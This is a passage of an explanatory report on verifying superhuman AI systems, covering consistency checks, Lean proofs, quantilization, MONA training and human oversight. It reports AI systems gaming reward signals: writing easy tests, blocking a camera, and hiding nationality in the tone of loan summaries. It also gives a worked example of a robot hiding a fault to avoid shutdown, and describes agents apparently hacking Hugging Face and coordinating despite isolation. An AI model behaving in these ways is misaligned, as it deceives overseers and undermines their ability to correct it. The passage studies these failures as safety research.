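To count failures, someone must be able to recognise them, and nobody can be sure from looking at a single move by a superhuman chess program that it is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead check whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, even though nobody yet knows the result.

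Researchers have tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, gives equivalent positions the same rating. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Suppose Leela rates such a position at +0.6 and its mirror image at −0.1. Both positions have the same true value, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.7, and at least one rating must be wrong by 0.35 or more. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can establish this.

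| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating moved by over 0.05 | Rating moved by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The first row makes Leela look worse than it would in normal play, because positions without pawns are rare in real games and Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference between each board and seven transformed versions of it. But one of the failures came from a master-level game, in which Leela recommended a rook move for Black that let White force checkmate. Once the move was on the board, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances dropped from 68% to zero.

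Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many of the larger failures when they used a search program to look for contradictory positions instead of picking positions at random. A low failure rate in random trials is therefore weak evidence of reliability when an opponent, or another program, is searching for failures.

Such checks also work on language models. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases. Telling the model to consider both questions before answering reduced this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains a model to pass one check can't assume it has become more consistent in general.

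Consistency checks can reveal errors, but a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. A chess program that rated every position at 0 would give the same rating when the board was rotated. KataGo's mistake about rings of stones could also go undetected, because a program that misjudges a ring may misjudge its mirror image in the same way.

### Proofs that nobody follows

Mathematics offers a stronger guarantee. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of an argument written in a formal language. The best known is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether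 anyone understands it.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the result.

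People still have to read the proved statement and the definitions it uses, but these can be short even when the proof is enormous. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis by Kallel and El Louadi of another set of AI-written results, in which the statements a person had to check were a small fraction of the whole.

#### The October manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated solutions to ten old problems, all with complete Lean proofs, according to Quartz (2026). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, with Lean proofs for only about 42% of the main results. Readers had to rely on the written arguments for the rest.

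The first withdrawals came within a day of OpenAI releasing 722 mathematics manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding them.

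Independent checks have since had mixed results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held after revision. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) compared some of the October release's Lean statements with the papers and judged several faithful, but did not rebuild the files to confirm that the proofs ran. Lean files covered only four of the nine manuscripts in one group of results.

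Some of the papers are also very hard to read. A mathematician writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Kim said the result had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. The proof had not yet been verified. An unreadable proof is much safer to build on if Lean has verified it than if nobody has checked it.

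#### Whether Lean checked the written argument

A Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof of the theorem into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check on the written proof would have been misled.

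Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. At one point, the written proof states a bound on a function that depends on four extra derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on). The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker, and it uses a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

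The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn the method or reuse an intermediate result, because the written version of a step may be wrong. An auditor would have the same problem with an AI system that submitted a verified plan and a separate explanation of it.

#### Whether the statement is the one people meant

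Lean can also certify a statement that differs from the one its users intended. It would accept a proof that all whole numbers that are both odd and even are prime, because no such numbers exist. A mistake in a real theorem's assumptions can similarly make the theorem apply to nothing or prove less than intended.

Such slips are common even among specialists. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems that researchers translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates whole papers automatically. Four experts compared its output with the originals and found 21 discrepancies in meaning, all in projects that Lean had accepted.

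The Yang–Mills problem asks, in part, whether a theory used throughout particle physics makes mathematical sense. In October 2026 OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists, which it described as part of this million-dollar prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the Lean code released later proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem doesn't accept that form as a solution unless other techniques establish further properties. If the blogger is right, the proof could be flawless and still not answer the question mathematicians had asked. Lean can't settle this dispute, because it is about what the question means.

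### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers also try to prove things about AI systems themselves. In the earlier example of a "cat" classifier for 10,000-pixel images, changing every pixel by up to one brightness level can move the score by at most 100. If a photograph scores 150 above the cut-off for "cat", no such change can alter the label. This calculation covers 3^10,000 images, too many to test one by one.

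Real networks are much harder to verify because their neurons typically switch on or off depending on the input, and each combination gives a different formula for the score. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues verified properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, including that it never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each of the system's networks had only 300 of these neurons, but that allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

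Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, calculate limits on the score that hold for many combinations at once. They can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), but large language models can have a trillion.

A statistical method works on larger image networks by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking a majority vote of the network's answers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used it to classify 71% of photographs in a standard test correctly, with a guarantee that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. That size limit is about a third of one brightness level per pixel when the change is spread evenly over a photograph of the usual size. The guarantee doesn't cover rain on the lens or a different camera angle.

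Such proofs also don't show that the original answer was right, since a wrong label can be just as stable. Larger computers won't fix this, because someone still has to state the property that needs proving. The aircraft system could be verified against its rules because they concerned distances, angles and speeds. Nobody knows how to write "someone may be trapped under the car" as a range of pixel values, or how to define "does not deceive its user" for every conversation a chatbot might have.

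### Where checking is cheap

It is often much easier to verify what a system produces than to verify the system. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and confirm the answer without knowing how someone found it. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices can be checked in the same way. In such tasks, people can let a machine search without restrictions as long as they check each result before using it and the search can't alter the check.

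Testing or verifying a strategy without understanding it depends on having a complete definition of success, which a proxy objective doesn't provide. Without one, people have to wait for results, and a bad strategy may do damage before there are enough results to judge it.

| Task | How people can check a result | Is it cheap? | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply matrices in fewer steps | Multiply out the algebra | Yes | Whether the method is faster on real computers |
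| Prove a theorem in Lean | Run the checker and read the statement | Mostly | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Write a program to a complete formal specification | Check a proof that the program meets it | Yes, if the proof exists | Whether the specification left something out |
| Choose a chess move | Look for contradictions, or play many games | Partly | Whether this particular move was best |
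| Recommend a drug dose | Run a trial | No | Rare side effects, and patients unlike those in the trial |
| Drive a car | Count crashes over hundreds of millions of miles | No | The next software update |
| Forecast events decades ahead | Look for contradictions, then wait | No | Whether a consistent forecast is true |
| Manage a nuclear crisis | Simulate it and examine the reasoning | No | How a real opponent would respond |

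## Would human-like caution or human oversight prevent these failures?

Developers have four main ways to add caution to an AI system. They can keep its choices close to what people would do, reward only steps an overseer can recognize as good, build in something like feeling, or put a person in charge. Researchers have tried the first two on small tasks, with some success. Artificial feeling is still mostly a proposal. The law often relies on human oversight, which researchers have tested far more than the others, often with discouraging results.

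### Staying close to human practice

Herbert Simon wrote, in a line that Caputo quotes, that people "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed giving machines a similar habit on purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her method, called quantilization. A quantilizer chooses as follows:

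1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a person would take each possible action.
2. It ranks the actions by their proxy score.
3. It keeps the best share *q* of the distribution. If *q* is 0.01, it keeps the actions that make up the top 1% of what people would do.
4. It picks one of these at random, favouring those that people would take more often.

If *q* is 1, the system imitates people. As *q* approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action that any person might take.

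Keeping only a share *q* of the distribution can multiply the probability of an action by 1/*q* at most, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

Suppose a person would cause a disaster in one decision out of a million. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer would cause one in at most 100 decisions out of a million, or one in 10,000. It would reach that limit only if every disastrous action scored in the top 1%. The limit holds even for disasters that no one has foreseen. But it applies to each decision separately. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63%, compared with 1% for the person.

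The choice of *q* matters a great deal. In the earlier model of a search for high scores, one option in 1,000 exploited a bug in the scoring. If people would choose all the options equally often, a quantilizer gets these results:

| Share kept (*q*) | Bugs among the options kept | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.002 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

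The average score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who looked only at the score would keep reducing *q* until only bugs remained. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that reducing *q* seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to build the same restraint into any new agent it creates. MIRI partially answers that it would be bizarre for a person to hand a decision to a ruthless maximiser, so a quantilizer would seldom do it. That answer is weaker now that programmers hand work to AI agents every day.

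#### What the method gives up

Google estimated that a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. If that is right, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would play it at most 1% of the time, however good it looked. To play it reliably, the program would need *q* = 0.0001, which would raise the limit on disasters in the example from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The method can't distinguish brilliant rare actions from terrible ones, so it has to allow both or discourage both.

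The human baseline must also be safe. If people cause a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, setting *q* = 0.01 only limits the quantilizer's disaster rate to 10%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires that the proxy score never greatly underestimate an action. Otherwise, people's average record may look safe only because the hidden benefits of some actions cancel the hidden harms of others, and a quantilizer might keep just the harmful ones.

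Carey also tried the method on three simple computer games. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy score measured how far it leaned forward. A program trained to maximise that score leaned over and fell. The maximisers gamed the score in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But quantilization was clearly better than plain imitation of people only in the hopping game, at *q* = 0.01, and was somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.

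#### When the human baseline is only a guess

Nobody has a list of how likely people are to take each possible action, so the system has to learn these probabilities from examples. Developers of language models already do something similar. During reinforcement learning, they commonly penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier version that was trained to predict text.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a weakness in this approach. A good predictor is uncertain about situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions that people would never take. Further training can then make those actions more likely. For example, if the predictor gives such an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that relies on this estimate could take the action 10% of the time.

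More training data helps only very slowly, because new situations keep arising. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Their mathematical argument concerns ideal predictors, but they also found that further training could exploit a real language model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They call that result bad but not catastrophic.

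Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. This would do part of the job that Simon gave to emotion, and nobody would need to foresee the particular danger. But an exact version would take an impossible amount of computing, and they had no way to test the idea in practice.

Other researchers apply similar caution when a model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that real quality can rise and then fall as this selection gets stricter, and proposes balancing the score against the model's usual behaviour. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that are atypical for the model. Both methods discourage exploits that depend on unusual answers, but they also make excellent unusual answers less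 likely to be chosen.

### Rewarding only steps that an overseer can judge

A different approach changes what the system learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so a step that looks pointless is reinforced if it leads to a high score later. This is how a program can learn a plan that nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose crediting each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

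ordinary credit = reward now + later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + overseer's approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be, made without seeing how it turns out. Because the training is short-sighted, any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's judgement.

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared the two kinds of training in three settings.

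#### Writing tests

A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a small reward if the tests were correct and a larger one if the program passed them. In an invented example, easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1, but the program then earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with 1.1 and the thorough ones with 0.7, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with only the initial 0.1, so the model gains nothing by writing easy tests.

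In the experiment, the model with ordinary training scored higher during training, when each model was graded on its own tests, but the MONA model's programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

#### Judging loans

A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

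With ordinary training, the model didn't mention nationality in its summaries but conveyed it through their tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. Her summary was favourable when the application said she was Welsh, but emphasised how little she had left when the only change was to say she was English. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

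The penalty did not teach the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

#### Blocking a camera

In a simple grid world, a program earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. The MONA program pushed in one box, as intended. It still worked despite some errors in the overseer's estimates, but large errors made it more likely to fail at the task unless the researchers let it plan further ahead.

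#### Where MONA stops working

Overseers' approval of a step must not depend on its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model then decided about each loan, the model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Overseers therefore can't judge a step by whether it worked, which would usually be their best evidence.

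MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as a chatbot flattering its user or a program containing a list of the expected answers. A system may also learn to make bad steps look good to the overseer, just as legibility training produced more persuasive mistakes. MONA removes only training's incentive for longer schemes, so a model might still pursue one because of habits it picked up elsewhere.

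The main drawback is losing good strategies that overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because its advantage surprised people. MONA probably wouldn't learn AlphaZero's bishop detour either, since a grandmaster who saw no point in it would not approve it. MONA can still produce systems that outperform people, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. The researchers prove that if the approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each step, the resulting system does at least as well as the expert.

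These tests are a modest start. Both language tasks had only two steps and used an early Gemini model, which the researchers had told to program badly so that training had something to improve. They also tried to test whether MONA would prevent bidders from colluding in an auction, but the bidders never settled into colluding even with ordinary training, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

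### Giving machines something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose machines that have to keep themselves in working order. Living things do this through homeostasis, which keeps body temperature, energy and other conditions within survivable limits. Man and Damasio treat feelings as mental signals of how well this is going, and argue that a machine with similar signals might come to care about what it does. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot would need to monitor its own internal state, and that soft robotics could supply suitable materials for its body.

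*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes a way to train a system using such signals. The system earns a reward whenever its body moves closer to an ideal state. Suppose a robot works best at 40°C and has reached 55°C. If it rests until it cools to 45°C, the gap shrinks from 15 degrees to 5 and it gains 10 points. If it takes on a job that heats it to 60°C, the gap grows to 20 degrees and it loses 5 points.

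This should make a robot careful with itself, but it gives the robot no reason to care about harming others. Forging an invoice, for example, wouldn't put its body at risk. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), who include Man and Damasio, therefore argue for machines with empathy. They say that most work on artificial empathy has focused on recognising people's emotions and responding suitably, which a sociopath can also do. In their view, only a machine that is itself vulnerable can have full empathy. USC Dornsife, Damasio's college, adds that AI lacks even the fear for themselves that restrains human sociopaths.

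Neither proposal includes evidence that such a machine would do less harm. Evidence from patients with ventromedial damage suggests that guilt and compassion restrain people, but adding emotion could make a system more dangerous, as strengthening a model's "desperate" pattern did in Anthropic's experiments.

Self-preservation is the greatest worry. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for hiding a fault and 1,000 points for being switched off. If reporting the fault carries a 2% chance of being switched off, the robot loses 20 points on average by reporting it, so it does better by hiding it. Without the penalty for being switched off, it would do better by reporting the fault. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier argument that a capable system trying to secure its rewards permanently would have to control threats to its physical integrity, including people. Man and Damasio would deliberately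 build in a form of the self-preservation goal that safety researchers fear will arise by accident.

Empathy might restrain such a machine if its concern for people reliably outweighed its concern for itself. Developers would have to test this in the situations where the machine had most reason to protect itself, without letting it recognise the test.

### Putting a person in charge

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for unexpected performance, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal also requires that they be able to ignore or reverse the system's decisions and halt it with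 a stop button or something similar.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The delay covers most of the Act's high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis.

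Naming automation bias in a law is useful, but people who know about a bias may still have it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

#### Accepting wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

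| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but were still right less than half the time.

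Training doctors in AI doesn't seem to stop its errors from misleading them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others.

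#### Rejecting good advice

People also override algorithms when they shouldn't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so some people notice things that it misses. A court that wanted useful oversight would have to identify these judges.

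Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. This is a problem for human oversight of unfamiliar strategies, because the most valuable ones are likely to come from systems that outperform people.

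Human oversight can easily make an accurate system worse, because there are far more right recommendations to override than wrong ones to correct. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An overseer who corrects 30% of the wrong ones and overrides 2% of the right ones removes 15 errors and adds 19. To break even, the overseer must be 19 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to override a right one. If only ten recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the overseer must be 99 times as likely. Oversight may still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are much more serious than the ones it adds.

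#### Why an unfamiliar but correct recommendation is the hardest case

Overseers have the same difficulty as auditors, because a good new strategy can look just like a blunder. In the earlier example, 30 of the 50 strange recommendations were improvements and 20 were blunders. If all 50 look equally strange, an overseer who overrides 80% of them prevents 16 blunders and loses 24 improvements. This is worth doing only if the average blunder does more than one and a half times as much harm as the average improvement does good. In medicine or a nuclear crisis, the average blunder may well do far more harm than that. But the benefit then comes from rejecting strange advice in general, which a simple rule could do without a person.

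Overseers also have a personal reason to reject strange advice. A doctor who follows it and loses a patient will have to explain why, but will probably never find out if advice they rejected would have saved a patient.

Some ways of reducing automation bias could make this worse. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. But someone who has committed to a familiar answer may be even less willing to accept an unfamiliar one. Managers can also plant known mistakes to keep overseers alert, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans, but this trains people to catch only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of.

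### Would any of this have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

A quantilizer based on human test-takers would probably have made each agent less likely to join the attack, since very few people would hack a company to get a better exam result. But about 1,200 agents were making decisions over several days, and only one had to find a way in and tell the others. After that, a system imitating people might have joined in, since people sometimes copy their peers.

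MONA might have helped during training if overseers had judged each step without regard to the final score. But that depends on whether training produced the behaviour, which outside researchers have not established. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because those systems could do only limited harm, but that advice looks less convincing after the attack.

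Fear might have stopped some agents, but others expected a check and might have tried even harder to get past it if they had been more afraid of failing.

A person reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files as they appeared would soon have fallen behind. But the agents were supposed to be isolated, so an overseer could have told from any message between them that something was wrong, even without understanding the plan. An automatic halt at the first message, like the trading halt in the flash crash, could have given people time to investigate. Someone would have had to set up the halt in advance, and it would have worked only if it covered the channel the agents used.
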